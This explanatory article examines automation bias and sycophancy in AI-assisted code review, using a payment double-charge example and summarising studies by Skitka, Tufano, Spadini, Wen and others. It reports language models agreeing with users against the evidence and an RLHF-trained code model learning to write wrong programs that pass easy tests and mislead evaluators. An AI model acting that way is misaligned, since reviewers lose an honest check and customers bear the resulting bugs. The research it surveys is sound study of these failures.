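# Automation bias and sycophancy in AI-assisted code and design review

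## What are automation bias and sycophancy, and where do they enter code review?

In code review, someone other than the author inspects a proposed code change before the team accepts it. Many software teams require it. Large language models, the type of AI system behind ChatGPT, now write changes, comment on them and answer human reviewers' questions.

That help can weaken the human check in two ways. Automation bias is a person's tendency to rely on a machine's output instead of checking for themselves, so that they overlook problems it missed or accept its mistakes. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to fit its answer to the user's stated or implied view at the expense of accuracy. Research on sycophancy began only with language models, but psychologists were studying automation bias in simulated cockpits long before those models could read code.

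### What a reviewer does, and what for

A change usually reaches its reviewers as a pull request, a proposal to merge one line of development into another. According to GitHub's *About pull requests*, it includes a description and discussion, the history of the edits, the results of automated tests, and the "diff", which shows the lines added or removed. Reviewers attach comments to particular lines. Once the required reviewers approve and the required tests pass, somebody merges the change and it becomes part of the product.

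Heander, Söderberg and Rydenfält (2025), in *Code Review as Decision-Making*, watched ten developers at a multinational software company carry out 34 reviews while thinking aloud. The developers began by trying to understand what the change was for and why someone had made it. Then they repeatedly worked out what a piece of the code did, assessed it, and decided whether to accept, reject, comment or look for more information. Heander and colleagues compare this to how fire commanders decide under pressure, by recognising a familiar kind of situation and taking the first action that seems likely to work. On this account, a review is a series of quick judgements based on experience, and an AI's output can replace any of them.

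Bacchelli and Bird (2013), in *Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges Of Modern Code Review*, asked 873 programmers at Microsoft why they review code. Finding defects was the top reason for 44% of them, and improving the code in ways that do not affect correctness, such as readability, was the top reason for 39%. Smaller groups put spreading knowledge or keeping the team aware of changes first. But of the 570 review comments that Bacchelli and Bird sorted, only 14% concerned defects, and most of those defects were small logic errors. Reviewers said the hard part was understanding the change.

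*The End of Code Review* (2026) uses this record to argue that coding agents, AI systems that write and edit code on their own, supersede human inspection. It cites another Microsoft study, by Czerwonka and colleagues, which concluded that reviews mostly fail to catch deep logic errors. If so, reviewers have less error detection to lose by relying on an AI than teams tend to assume.

But review also determines who is responsible for the code. In *Quo Vadis, Code Review?*, Dorner, Thode and colleagues (2025) surveyed 100 developers at five companies about the next five years. Many expected AI to write and review more code, but respondents repeatedly insisted that people must stay responsible, and some mentioned lawsuits. Engineers' accounts in *Engagement in Code Review* (2025) suggest that the team shares responsibility when colleagues review the code, but an engineer who takes advice from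 a language model bears it alone.

### A payment that goes through twice

Consider an online shop whose payment service asks an outside card processor to charge customers' cards. Sometimes no answer arrives in time and the sale fails. A developer opens a pull request that makes the service try again:

```
repeat up to 3 times:
    key = new_random_key()
    reply = processor.charge(card, amount, key)
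    if reply arrived in time:
        return reply
```

The key is meant to prevent double charging, since the processor makes at most one charge per key. But this code creates a new key on every pass through the loop. If the first request succeeds but the reply is lost, the second request arrives with a new key, the processor treats it as a new purchase, and the customer pays twice. Moving the line that creates the key above the loop fixes the bug. The automated tests pass either way because their stand-in processor never charges a card before it times out.

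A reviewer can find this defect by reading five lines and asking what a missing reply means. The defect is also easy to miss, because the code has retries, a retry limit and a key, as a careful version would.

### Automation bias

Relying on a machine is often sensible, so the definition must distinguish reliance from overreliance. In 1997 Parasuraman and Riley described two opposite failures in how people use automation. Misuse is overreliance, which leads to poor monitoring and biased decisions. Disuse is neglect of an aid, commonly after too many false alarms. They trace many of those alarms to designers who ignore how rare the dangerous condition is. Developers are likely to ignore an AI reviewer that flags twenty sound lines for every real defect. Calibrated reliance lies between misuse and disuse, and means trusting a tool as much as its accuracy on the task warrants. *Trusting the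 Tool* (2026), a study of AI systems that audit code for security flaws, applies the same standard to an AI's trust in other software.

Automation bias is a form of misuse that produces two kinds of error, which Skitka defines in *Automation*, a report to NASA on research with Kathleen Mosier. In an error of omission, a person misses a problem because the automated aid did not detect it. In an error of commission, a person follows the aid's instruction without checking it against other information, or despite information that contradicts it.

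Both kinds of error can occur in the payment service. Suppose an AI review of the code above suggests a clearer variable name and adding a missing log entry, but doesn't mention the key. The reviewer deals with those two comments and approves the code, which is an error of omission. Now suppose the author had written the code correctly, with the key above the loop, but the AI review reports the reuse of one key as a fault and recommends a new key for each attempt. The reviewer asks for the change and the author makes it. This is an error of commission, because the review has introduced the double charge. Spinellis (2026), in *Why reviewing AI-generated code is devilishly hard*, gives simpler examples for AI-written code: accepting a duplicated routine, and failing to notice that an error handler or a test is missing.

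Skitka's first experiment shows how large the effect can be, but it doesn't show that aids do harm. Eighty undergraduates flew simulated flights, tracking a target with a joystick while watching gauges and a map. Half had an automated aid that reported events and gave instructions. Out of 100 events, the aid failed to report six and gave a wrong instruction for six more. The students knew that the aid could fail and that the gauges were always right.

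Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, compared with 0.18 for students without it. The aided students also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, and 23% of them followed all six. They made these errors even though they underestimated the aid's reliability, putting it at about 81% when it was 94%. Over all 100 events, they still did better than the unaided group, with about 89 correct responses against 84, because the aid was usually right and helped them catch events that the others missed. These were students using a joystick, so neither the bias nor the benefit necessarily carries over to engineers reading code.

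*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review by Parasuraman and Manzey, treats automation bias together with complacency, in which people pay less attention to an automated task when manual tasks compete with it. A reviewer who fits reviews in between stretches of their own programming is in a similar position. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) finds evidence of automation bias with newer AI tools too, and suggests that its size and persistence depend on the task, the interface and who is accountable.

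Automation bias is easy to confuse with anchoring, in which the first judgement a person sees influences the one they then form. An anchor can come from a person as well as a machine. If a colleague's opening comment on the payment change is "low risk, mostly tidying", it can affect how the next reviewer judges the whole change. Zhou, Saghi and colleagues (2026), in *Cognitive Biases in LLM-Assisted Software Development*, note that anchoring was already familiar in ordinary programming, where developers stick too closely to the first approach they try. An AI review that arrives before the human one can cause both biases. The reviewer may skip checks that the AI seems to have done, and may start from its verdict when doing the rest.

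### Sycophancy

Sycophancy usually means that a language model gives answers that match the user's beliefs rather than truthful ones, a definition *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) credits to Sharma and colleagues. *Your Wish Is My Commit* (2026) summarises their evidence, which includes models that drop correct answers when a user pushes back, and human preference data that can reward such behaviour in training.

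*When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (Li, Barry and colleagues, 2026) proposes a test for sycophancy that requires all three of these conditions: the user signals what they believe or want, the model's response shifts towards that signal, and the shift reduces accuracy, scrutiny or appropriate correction. Agreement alone is not enough, because the user may be right.

Suppose a reviewer tells an assistant that the payment change looks safe because every request has its own key, and asks whether it agrees. The reviewer has stated a view, which meets one condition for sycophancy. The other two are met if the assistant confirms that the change is safe but would have pointed out the double charge in reply to a neutral question. If the assistant makes the same mistake however the question is worded, it is wrong about the code but not sycophantic. Nor is it sycophantic if it changes its answer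 because the reviewer pastes in the processor's documentation. *Pander Score* (2026) includes this exception in its definition, counting only support that follows the user's apparent stance beyond any new evidence the user has supplied.

Researchers still dispute how broadly to define sycophancy. Some include praise, validation and softened criticism, which they call social sycophancy, as distinct from a change in the model's judgement. *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy* (Isley, Gaebler and colleagues, 2026) gives a good reason to keep the two separate. In the study, a model rewrote online comments that told people they were in the wrong in a personal dispute, so that the comments showed more understanding of the other side. The verdict stayed the same in 97.9% of cases, yet common measures scored the new versions as markedly more socially sycophantic. In code review, the concern is sycophancy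 that changes the verdict. A polite objection such as "I see why a fresh key per request looks safer, but it lets the customer pay twice" still gives the reviewer the information they need.

### One belongs to the person, the other to the model

Automation bias is a property of the reviewer, while sycophancy is a property of the assistant, so researchers test for them differently. They test for automation bias by varying the machine output people see and observing what those people do. For sycophancy, they keep the code the same, vary what the user appears to think, and observe the model's answer.

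Automation bias and sycophancy can each occur without the other. Students made errors by following Skitka's monitoring aid, which had no access to their opinions and so could not have flattered them. An ordinary bug scanner that reports no problems can mislead a reviewer in the same way. An assistant can also be sycophantic without causing harm. It may drop its objection as soon as the reviewer calls the retry safe, but the reviewer may still trace what happens when a reply gets lost and find the fault.

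Automation bias and sycophancy are most harmful when they occur together. For example, a reviewer half believes that a retry is safe and asks the assistant about it. The assistant picks up that belief from the wording of the question and repeats it with supporting reasons. The reviewer then counts the answer as a second opinion in favour of the change, although it only repeats their own.

There is some evidence that sycophancy encourages this kind of trust. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) reports two experiments with 1,604 participants, in which people who discussed personal disputes with a sycophantic model trusted it more and became more convinced that they were in the right. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) describes earlier work in which participants also rated such models as less biased. None of this research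 involved code, where a failing test can settle a disagreement in a way that isn't possible in a personal dispute. But it does suggest that users may not notice sycophancy, because it looks to them like good judgement.

### Four points of contact

When an AI wrote the change, the reviewer faces mainly automation bias, of both kinds: accepting faulty code because it looks finished, and failing to ask what the model left out. According to *Trust-Calibrated Code Review* (2026), such changes are typically larger than human ones, spread over more files, and written with the same confidence throughout, so the reviewer can't tell where to look hardest. A model may also write the description. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (2026) describes a hypothetical case, not a measured one, in which an author approves an AI-generated link to the wrong issue without checking it. Later tools then summarise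 the change on a false premise and pick reviewers with the wrong expertise. A description reading "adds safe retries with a unique key per request" would do similar damage to the payment review. Sycophancy can also enter before review, between the author and the coding agent. *Your Wish Is My Commit* studies an analogue of this, in which agents keep modifying code when no change is warranted.

Because the AI reviewed the change first, the human reviewer may make an error of omission by taking the absence of a comment as a sign that the code is sound, or may anchor on the issues the AI did raise. Following one of the AI's comments when it is wrong is an error of commission. One developer whom Dorner and colleagues surveyed said that when AI both writes and reviews code, it will not catch a mistake because it made that mistake. If the model that wrote the retry loop took a fresh key to be the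 safe choice, it may well approve that choice on review.

When a reviewer asks an assistant about a change, the reviewer's own words become part of the input, and sycophancy becomes the main risk. *Evaluating the Impact of Explainable AI on Trust in AI-Assisted Code Review* (2026) cites an analysis of 229 comments from 205 pull requests in which reviewers often brought in ChatGPT's suggestions as supporting evidence. Reviewers looking for support have usually formed a view already, and their questions tend to reveal it. How a team sets up its tool therefore affects which bias is more likely. *Rethinking Code Review Workflows with LLM Assistance* (2025) describes a field experiment at the Swedish company WirelessCar with two versions of an assistant, one that delivered a review upfront and one that answered questions on demand. Developers preferred the upfront review overall, though this depended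 on how well they knew the code and how serious the change was, and their preference doesn't show which version led to better reviews. The upfront version is more open to omission and anchoring, and less exposed to sycophancy towards the reviewer.

An AI can also comment on a design document. In design review, people inspect a plan for a system, such as its structure, interfaces and trade-offs, usually before any code exists. For the payment service, the plan might be a sentence promising up to three retries, with no mention of keys. All three biases can enter here. An AI's comments about speed and logging can set the agenda for the meeting (anchoring), and the reviewers may assume duplicate charges are covered because the AI raised no concern (automation bias). The author also argues for their choices in the document, which gives the model a cue to agree before anyone has asked it a question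 (sycophancy). Errors are harder to expose than in code because there is nothing to run. Li and colleagues make the related point that when open-ended advice has no clear right answer, it is difficult to tell deference from reasonable support. Developers in Dorner and colleagues' survey expected human reviewers to spend more of their time on architecture as AI takes over routine checks, which would move them towards reviews where wrong answers are hardest to catch.

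## Does reading an AI review first change what experts find?

Reading an AI review first may help reviewers find defects they would have missed, or it may draw their attention away from what the AI left out. The most direct evidence comes from *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues, 2024), an experiment that compared reviews professional developers wrote from scratch with reviews they wrote after reading one by GPT-4. Developers who started from the AI's review reported more issues in total but found no more of the defects the researchers had planted.

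### 29 developers, 72 reviews, 48 injected defects

Of the 29 participants, 28 were working as developers and one had worked as a developer before starting a graduate degree. They had been programming for 11.4 years on average. Most had both reviewed other people's code and had their own reviewed, though three had never taken part in a code review.

Tufano and colleagues prepared six small programs, including a stopwatch, a to-do list and a converter that turns decimal numbers into binary, hexadecimal or Roman numerals. Each program had a Java and a Python version. The 12 versions ranged from 75 to 528 lines, and the researchers injected 48 defects into them, between one and seven in each. About 70% of the defects were maintainability problems, such as duplicated code, overlong functions and comments that no longer matched the code. Others were logic errors, such as the converter using base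 8 instead of base 16 for hexadecimal numbers. The researchers chose this mix to resemble what reviewers report in practice.

They asked each developer to review three different programs, one in each of these conditions:

- By hand, with no AI review.
- With a review by GPT-4, which the researchers had prompted for "a detailed code review" of the program.
- With a complete list. The researchers wrote a comment for every injected defect, had ChatGPT rephrase the comments, and told the developers that the review was automatic. This imitated a future tool that misses nothing important.

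In the two conditions with a supplied review, the developer's editor already showed that review's comments, attached to particular lines. The developer could keep, reword or delete them and add new ones before submitting the final review. Some developers didn't finish all three tasks, so the researchers selected 72 reviews, 24 per condition, so that each condition covered the same programs equally often.

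| | By hand | With GPT-4's review | With the complete list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Issues in the supplied review (mean) | none | 8.8 | 4.0 |
| Supplied issues that developers kept (mean) | none | 7.1 | 4.0 |
| Issues in the final review (mean) | 7.7 | 11.8 | 9.6 |
| Injected defects in the final review | 50% (median) | 50% (median) | usually 100% |
| Different lines commented on, over all 24 reviews | 484 | 371 | 407 |
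| Minutes spent, mean (median) | 42 (37) | 56 (42) | 57 (50) |
| Confidence from 1 to 5 (mean) | 3.5 | 3.7 | 3.8 |

### More comments, but no more of the injected defects

On average, GPT-4's reviews identified 42% of the injected defects. Developers who started from those reviews finished with a median of 50%, the same as developers working by hand. The difference was also almost exactly zero in a regression that adjusted for the program, the language, the type of defect and the developer's experience. But the standard error that Tufano and colleagues report is large enough that an AI review could have halved or doubled the odds of finding a given defect.

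The additional issues in the AI-assisted reviews tended to be less serious. Two developers from outside the study rated severity from 1 (the author need not fix it before approval) to 3 (a showstopper). The injected defects averaged 2.2, other issues that people found by hand averaged 1.8, and GPT-4's other issues averaged 1.6. The raters agreed only modestly overall, but they gave opposite ratings to just 5% of the issues. GPT-4 missed the base-8 error in the number converter, but in a comment that both raters considered minor, it called a method's logic sound and suggested adding comments to explain it.

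Starting from an AI review did not save time either. The average times in the table are higher with a supplied review, although the differences are not statistically significant. Even when every comment was correct, developers had to read each one, understand it and check it against the code. They spent an average of 17 minutes reading and writing comments with the complete list, compared with 12 minutes by hand.

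Field data on speed are mixed. Atlassian's account of its own AI reviewer, *developer productivity improved with rovo dev*, credits the tool with speeding up development cycles by 30.8%. But *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) cites an industrial study of 4,335 pull requests in which closing a pull request took longer on average with automated review. In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), a survey of 2,590 people at a large software company, those who used AI review did not report less difficulty keeping up with the volume of pull requests.

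Developers' confidence in their reviews also stayed about the same, though one might have feared that the AI review would make them surer of their work. Tufano and colleagues suggest that confidence didn't change much because a list of possible problems doesn't help anyone understand the program.

### What the developers added to the list

Tufano and colleagues report that developers kept 89% of the issues GPT-4 raised, on average, but the mean counts, 7.1 kept out of 8.8, give 81%. Dividing one mean by the other weights every issue equally, so long reviews count for more, while averaging the percentage kept in each review weights every review equally. For example, if one developer keeps all four issues in a review and another keeps nine out of fourteen, they keep 72% of the issues overall, but the average of their two percentages is 82%. The paper doesn't explain how it calculated the 89%,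 but an average over reviews would exceed 81% if developers kept a smaller share of the issues in longer reviews.

The developers also added fewer issues of their own, about 4.7 per review (the total minus the issues they kept) compared with 7.7 when they worked by hand. Part of that drop is harmless, because nobody needs to report a problem that is already on the list. Atlassian's finding that people wrote 35.6% fewer review comments once its AI reviewer was in use is ambiguous in the same way. The AI may have already covered some of their points, or they may have looked less carefully.

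The injected defects better indicate how hard the developers looked. If they kept every injected defect that GPT-4 had named, the increase from 42% to 50% means they found only about one in seven of the defects it had missed. The programs had four injected defects on average, so that is roughly one additional defect for every three reviews. This estimate is rough because it compares a mean with a median, but the developers clearly added little.

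If people and GPT-4 tend to notice unrelated things, developers would have found about half of those missed defects by hand. A developer who took GPT-4's list and then searched as thoroughly as usual would therefore have finished with about 71% of the injected defects. Developers reached only 50%, which would mean that they gave up most of their own search.

A less worrying explanation is that GPT-4 named the same easy defects that people spot anyway. The developers would then have finished near 50% with or without its list, even if they searched exactly as before. Tufano and colleagues' regression doesn't separate the defects GPT-4 named from those it left out, so it can't show which explanation is right. A direct test would compare how often people found the defects missing from the AI's review when they had that review and when they didn't.

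People and GPT-4 may notice different things. In *Studying Quality Improvements Recommended via Manual and Automated Code Review* (Crupi, Tufano and Bavota, 2026), a later version of GPT-4 reviewed code from 179 real pull requests. It suggested about 2.4 times as many changes as the human reviewers had, but raised only 10% of the points they had made. If the overlap in the experiment was similarly small, developers who searched normally should have done much better than 50%.

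The locations of the comments also suggest that developers searched more narrowly when they started from GPT-4's review. The 24 reviews that developers wrote by hand covered 484 different lines of code, while the 24 that started from GPT-4's covered 371, or 23% fewer. With GPT-4's review, developers tended to comment on the same lines as one another, though individually they did not comment on fewer lines. On the Java number converter, for example, three developers working by hand raised eight issues in places that neither of the other two had marked, compared with three issues for the three developers who had GPT-4's review.

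Some of this overlap is automatic, since any comment that two developers both kept stayed attached to the same line. Tufano and colleagues also report no significance test for the totals. Still, the overlap matters to a team that has two people review each change, because the second reviewer is less likely to notice what the first one missed if both started from the same list.

These figures make it likely that the AI review narrowed the developers' search, though the experiment doesn't show by how much. Defects missed for this reason are errors of omission. Skitka's students made such errors too, but their aid was right often enough that they still did better overall than students without one. GPT-4 missed more than half of the injected defects, so its contribution only roughly offset the search it displaced.

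Developers found no more injected defects with the AI review than without it, even though the review already listed 42% of them. They also found no fewer, so Crupi and colleagues went too far when they later called it "counterproductive" to start reviewers off with an AI review. Tufano and colleagues recommend showing the AI's review only after the person has finished their own, though they did not test that order.

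### The experiment did not test bad advice

The experiment could not measure errors of commission (accepting wrong advice) because the researchers planted no false comments. Every comment on the complete list was correct, and nobody checked whether GPT-4's comments were true. Developers kept most of GPT-4's comments, but this is not evidence of a mistake. They also dropped about one in five, so they were not accepting everything without question.

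Developers may have kept too many of GPT-4's comments on the small programs. Crupi and colleagues judged a sample of 292 AI comments that matched nothing the human reviewers had written, and found only about 40% of them meaningful. If GPT-4's comments were of similar quality, a good number of those the developers kept were not worth the author's time. But a pointless comment is much less harmful than one that would introduce a bug if followed, such as the advice to create a new key for every payment attempt.

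*The effect of complexity and provenance on code review decisions* (2026) comes closer to testing errors of commission. Its 385 participants reviewed a code change and decided whether to accept a suggested revision, which was sometimes wrong. They accepted wrong revisions more often when the code was complex. Labeling the suggestion as coming from an AI or a human made no statistically supported difference.

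### A colleague's comment can widen the search

In *Primers or Reminders?*, Spadini, Çalikli and Bacchelli (2020) asked much the same question about comments from human reviewers, four years before Tufano and colleagues' experiment. Most review tools show each reviewer what earlier reviewers have written. The researchers suspected that this would make reviewers look for more of whatever an earlier comment mentioned and overlook other kinds of bug, because of availability bias, the tendency to be swayed by whatever comes to mind most easily.

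The researchers recruited 85 developers online, 73% of whom had at least three years of professional experience. Each developer reviewed one of two short Java changes, both of which contained two bugs of one type and one of another. About half saw a comment, supposedly from an earlier reviewer, that pointed out one of the two matching bugs. The rest saw no comments. The researchers then counted how many developers found the other matching bug and how many found the bug of the different type.

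In one of the changes, the comment was about a "null", or missing, value that would crash the program when other code passed it in. Reviewers rarely look for this because they assume the other code has already checked. Of the 21 developers who saw the comment, 13 found the second bug of this type, compared with only 2 of the 17 who saw no comment. Reviewers normally look for the bug of the different type, and 14 of the 21 who saw the comment found it, compared with 14 of the 17 who saw no comment. This difference is not statistically significant.

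The comment on the other change was about a corner case, an unusual input that the code handled wrongly. Developers look for such cases anyway, and the comment made little difference. Of the 22 developers who saw the comment, 10 found the second corner-case bug and 13 found the bug of a different type. Of the 25 who didn't see it, 8 found the second corner-case bug and 16 found the other.

Spadini and colleagues concluded that existing comments remind reviewers of things they would otherwise forget, without distracting them from other issues. In a separate test, the researchers briefly flashed words containing the letter T and then asked how common that letter is in English. About 70% of the developers showed availability bias in this test, so a general immunity to the bias does not explain the result.

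### Why the two experiments may differ

These results may conflict less than they seem to. In both Java changes, developers who had seen a comment were somewhat less likely to find the bug of the different type. Spadini and colleagues argue that even a much larger sample would have revealed only a trivial effect. But in the change with the null bugs, the share who found it fell from 82% to 67%, a drop that would matter to most teams if real. Groups of about 20 people could easily be too small to detect a drop of that size, so the experiment gives only weak evidence that a comment does no harm, though it gives good evidence that one can help.

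The amount of feedback may also explain the difference. A single comment about one bug doesn't look like a complete review, so the reader has reason to keep looking. GPT-4's reviews averaged about nine issues each, and a reader might naturally assume they covered the whole program. GPT-4's comments also served as a draft of the developer's own review, and someone editing a draft may feel finished once every item on it is settled. Spadini and colleagues, by contrast, told their developers to find as many bugs as they could and to ignore style and design.

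The comment's content probably matters too. The comment about null values raised a question that developers don't usually ask, and they could ask it again about the next piece of code. In the payment service, a colleague might ask what happens if the reply to a refund request gets lost. A reviewer who reads this may well ask the same about the charge and find the bug that charges customers twice. A suggestion to rename a variable raises no such question. GPT-4 may also have provided some useful reminders, but Tufano and colleagues did not plant matching pairs of bugs, so their experiment was not set up to detect that effect.

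It seems less likely that developers treat a machine's comments differently from a person's. The experiment with 385 participants found no supported effect of labelling a suggestion as a machine's or a person's, but it measured whether people accepted the suggestion, not how widely they searched. Nobody appears to have shown reviewers the same comments under a human's name and an AI's, then counted what they found in the rest of the code.

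### Would the result hold with newer models?

The developers in Tufano and colleagues' study worked under conditions unlike those of an ordinary review. They read entire programs that required no special knowledge, whereas most reviewers see a change to a large system that they partly know. They used the AI reviewer for only one or two tasks, too little time to learn what it tends to miss. The study also had only 24 reviews per condition, and the researchers warn that it may be too small and ask others to repeat it.

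No one seems to have tested this with a model from 2025 or 2026. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, from October 2026, still relies on the 2024 experiment to describe how AI reviews affect expert reviewers. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI*, from May 2026, calls for studies that compare people alone, AI alone and both together, to see whether AI directs reviewers to important issues or encourages shallow review.

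The closest study to a follow-up is *Evaluating the Impact of Explainable AI on Trust in AI-Assisted Code Review*, in which 34 people, 16 of them professional developers, judged nine small Python changes after seeing a verdict from GPT-4o, a successor to GPT-4. They agreed with the verdict 89% of the time when the AI also gave its reasons. However, every participant saw an AI verdict on every change, so without a group that worked alone, we can't tell how many of those decisions the AI influenced.

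Developers who received the complete list kept practically everything on it, so they finished with nearly all of the injected defects, which hints at what a better model would do. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), a study from OpenAI, found something similar with a real model trained to criticise code. People wrote more comprehensive critiques with the model's help than without it, but these were no more comprehensive than the critiques the model wrote alone. People mainly helped by removing invented problems and nitpicks.

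In both cases, people's findings depended mostly on what was on the list. Current models are much stronger than GPT-4, so a reviewer who keeps the AI's findings and adds little may now catch more defects than one who works without AI. The defects that get through would then be mainly those the AI misses, and a second reviewer who starts from the same list would probably miss them too.

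## Why do reviewers approve wrong code that looks right?

Reviewers rarely work out everything a piece of code does, so they can miss a defect even when no AI review has drawn their attention away from it. They look for signs that usually accompany correct code, such as a familiar structure, names that match the description, and right results on a few simple inputs. These shortcuts work well as long as faults tend to appear where reviewers look.

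A careful reviewer of the payment service might test a charge that succeeds at once and one where the card processor is down for the first two attempts. Both charges go through correctly. Few people would think to test the lost reply that causes the double charge.

Training can make the problem worse. Many developers of language models use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate a model's answers, a second model learns to predict those ratings, and the developers adjust the first model to score well. If the raters rely on shortcuts, the developers can unintentionally train the model to produce code that satisfies those shortcuts, whether or not the code is correct. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports the same pattern outside code, where RLHF raised user satisfaction and also made misleading language more common.

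### Rewarding a model for passing two easy tests

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) appears to be the first study to test this directly with people judging code. In a pilot, the evaluators mostly checked a program by running a few tests of their own with simple inputs, 2.4 tests on average. The researchers had too few human verdicts on code to train a reward model, so they used a rule to imitate the evaluators.

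Wen and colleagues first trained a small code model (7 billion parameters) to imitate correct solutions to programming puzzles. They then trained it on more puzzles, rewarding it whenever its program passed the two easiest tests for the puzzle. They counted a program as correct only if it passed all the tests for its puzzle, 34 on average.

The rule approximated these evaluators' verdicts well. Their verdicts correlated at 0.59 with the two-test reward and 0.49 with true correctness. Different evaluators' verdicts correlated with each other at 0.63, only slightly more than with the two-test reward.

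Ten computer science or electronic engineering students, all experienced in Python, then judged programs the model had written before and after this training, without knowing which version wrote each one. They had ten minutes per program, could run it on their own test cases, and earned more money for correct verdicts.

After the training, the students' approval rate rose by 14.3 percentage points, although the share of correct programs barely changed. Their verdicts were wrong 45.7% of the time, up from 31.3%. On puzzles that both versions got wrong, the false approval rate rose from 29.6% to 47.9%.

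The students spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds on average, against 540) and wrote slightly more tests, with more variety, so laziness doesn't explain the change. Nine of the ten made more errors than before, though with so few people the result is only just statistically significant (p = 0.049).

### The convincing programs were harder to read

The trained model's programs had fewer helper functions and more tangled control flow than the original model's. Students who could follow the original model's code often found the mistake by reading it. When they couldn't follow the code, they relied on tests. The original model's wrong programs typically failed a student's first test, but training had made wrong programs more likely to pass these tests. One of the trained model's programs passed all four tests that a student wrote, and the student was certain it was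 correct, but it passed only 26.8% of the full set.

The training also removed some of the warning signs that students looked for. For example, they often began by scanning for code that might read past the end of a list, and the trained model wrote less code of that kind.

These students had to decide whether a program was correct, however messy it was, but a reviewer at work can send back a tangled change and ask for a simpler one. That protects a team only against errors that reviewers miss because the code is hard to read. It would not help with the payment loop, whose five lines are already clear.

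Wen and colleagues also trained a version of the model that was rewarded only when its program passed every test. Its programs became correct more often, and false approvals rose much less than under the two-test reward. The students' confidence matched the programs' correctness better. This comparison is the best evidence that the weak reward caused the damage, rather than training in general.

### How much of this result can one trust?

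Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found serious faults in the training code. They focused on a companion experiment in which a model answered questions about stories. The code had cut most of the stories so short that the model couldn't have known the answer. When they supplied the full stories and switched to a newer model, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%, and they did not reproduce the original finding.

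The programming experiment had a milder version of the fault. The training code cut off roughly 30% of the puzzle descriptions and limited the model's answers to 384 tokens (words or pieces of words), which may have pushed the model towards dense, hard-to-read code. But Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the programming training or the human study. In another version of their critique, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, they write that they would be "somewhat surprised" if these faults explained most of the programming result. In the same version, Wen and colleagues replied that such cuts are common in training software.

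The run rewarded for true correctness probably used the same length limits. If so, those limits aren't enough on their own to mislead people. They could still account for part of the effect, so the size of the increase in false approvals is less certain than its direction.

Even without the faults, the experiment would be a poor guide to how often professional reviewers make mistakes. The evaluators were students judging puzzles under a ten-minute limit, and they used about nine minutes on average. The researchers also designed the reward around these evaluators' habits. A commercial model learns from many raters and many kinds of feedback, so its training may fit any one reviewer's shortcuts less closely.

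### Later evidence from people

Nobody seems to have repeated the human programming study with a newer model. *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (Kaufman, Murali, et al., 2026) reports the closest later experiment, which gave a smaller task to 86 Python programmers, two-thirds of them professional developers. Each programmer saw a series of short functions, each with an assertion, which is a line of code that checks a result and raises an error if the check fails. An older GPT model had written the assertions, and the programmers decided whether each one described its function correctly.

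The participants recognised 74% of the correct assertions but only 49% of the wrong ones, so they approved about half of the wrong assertions. Their confidence was roughly 4 out of 5 whether they were right or wrong.

One function returned the items that two lists have in common, listing each item once. The wrong assertion required duplicates to be kept, so if 1 appeared twice in the first list, the result had to contain two 1s. Only 10% of the programmers who saw this assertion rejected it, while 92% of those who saw the correct one accepted it. The wrong assertion includes sorting, both lists and a count of one, much as the payment code includes retries and a key.

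In a follow-up study, ten people thought aloud while judging five assertions each. They often compared the parts of an assertion with the parts of the description, which catches missing conditions more easily than subtly wrong ones. Many also worked through an input that would make the assertion fail, but usually to confirm a suspicion they already had. Reviewers may therefore never try such an input on wrong code that doesn't look suspicious. Consistent with this, programmers took 97 seconds on average when they accepted a wrong assertion and 123 seconds when they caught one.

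Some assertions came with a comment in plain English, but even accurate comments didn't significantly improve people's judgements. When a comment left out one of the assertion's conditions, people judged less accurately than with an exact comment and felt more confident than with no comment. A vague but fluent description of a pull request could plausibly have the same effect.

METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) gives a more favourable picture of experts. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, asked four maintainers of established open-source projects to review 296 changes written by AI agents. The maintainers knew that the changes had passed automated tests, but not whether a person or an AI had written them. They also reviewed human-written changes that the projects had already merged, and accepted 68% of them. After adjusting for that rate,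 METR estimated that about half of the agents' test-passing changes would not be merged.

So these experts did not approve changes just because they passed the tests. Some of their objections were about style, but others were that a change didn't fix the problem or broke other code. They knew their projects well and could reject a change for being badly written. But METR didn't look for hidden defects in the changes that the maintainers accepted, so the study can't show how many they approved wrongly.

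### Newer models still produce wrong code that passes tests

Much of the training for current code models uses automated tests as the reward, with no human rater. This removes the rater's shortcuts, but tests have gaps too. Although Wen and colleagues used two easy tests on purpose, ordinary tests can also reward wrong code. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, audited programs that such tests had apparently rewarded by mistake and confirmed that about 48% of them were wrong. Zhang did not study whether people found the resulting programs convincing.

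Agents often produce code that looks right but is wrong. In *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026) found that a stronger set of tests rejected 18.6% of 14,446 changes by 39 agents that had passed the tests of a widely used benchmark. They then asked three Claude 5.5 models to review 55 wrong changes and 35 correct ones. The models could read the whole project and run tests of their own. Even at the highest effort setting in the study, each accepted at least 45% of the wrong changes.

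That figure probably overstates the failure. For 32 of the 55 wrong changes, the original request may not have required the behaviour that the stronger tests check, so approving those 32 could be reasonable. Still, current AI reviewers have some of the same trouble as people, even though they don't get tired or run short of time. A team that adds an AI review to catch plausible errors can't assume that the AI will notice what its human reviewers miss.

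Some of this code does get accepted. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examined accepted changes that agents had written to make software faster. Of 30 such changes, 18 delivered the improvement by the study's criterion, while 9 brought no significant gain or made the software slower. In 17 of 28 cases, the tests that came with the change also passed on the old code. Such tests can't show that the change worked, but a reviewer who sees new tests passing may well take them as proof.

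### 2,013 actions by 14 developers

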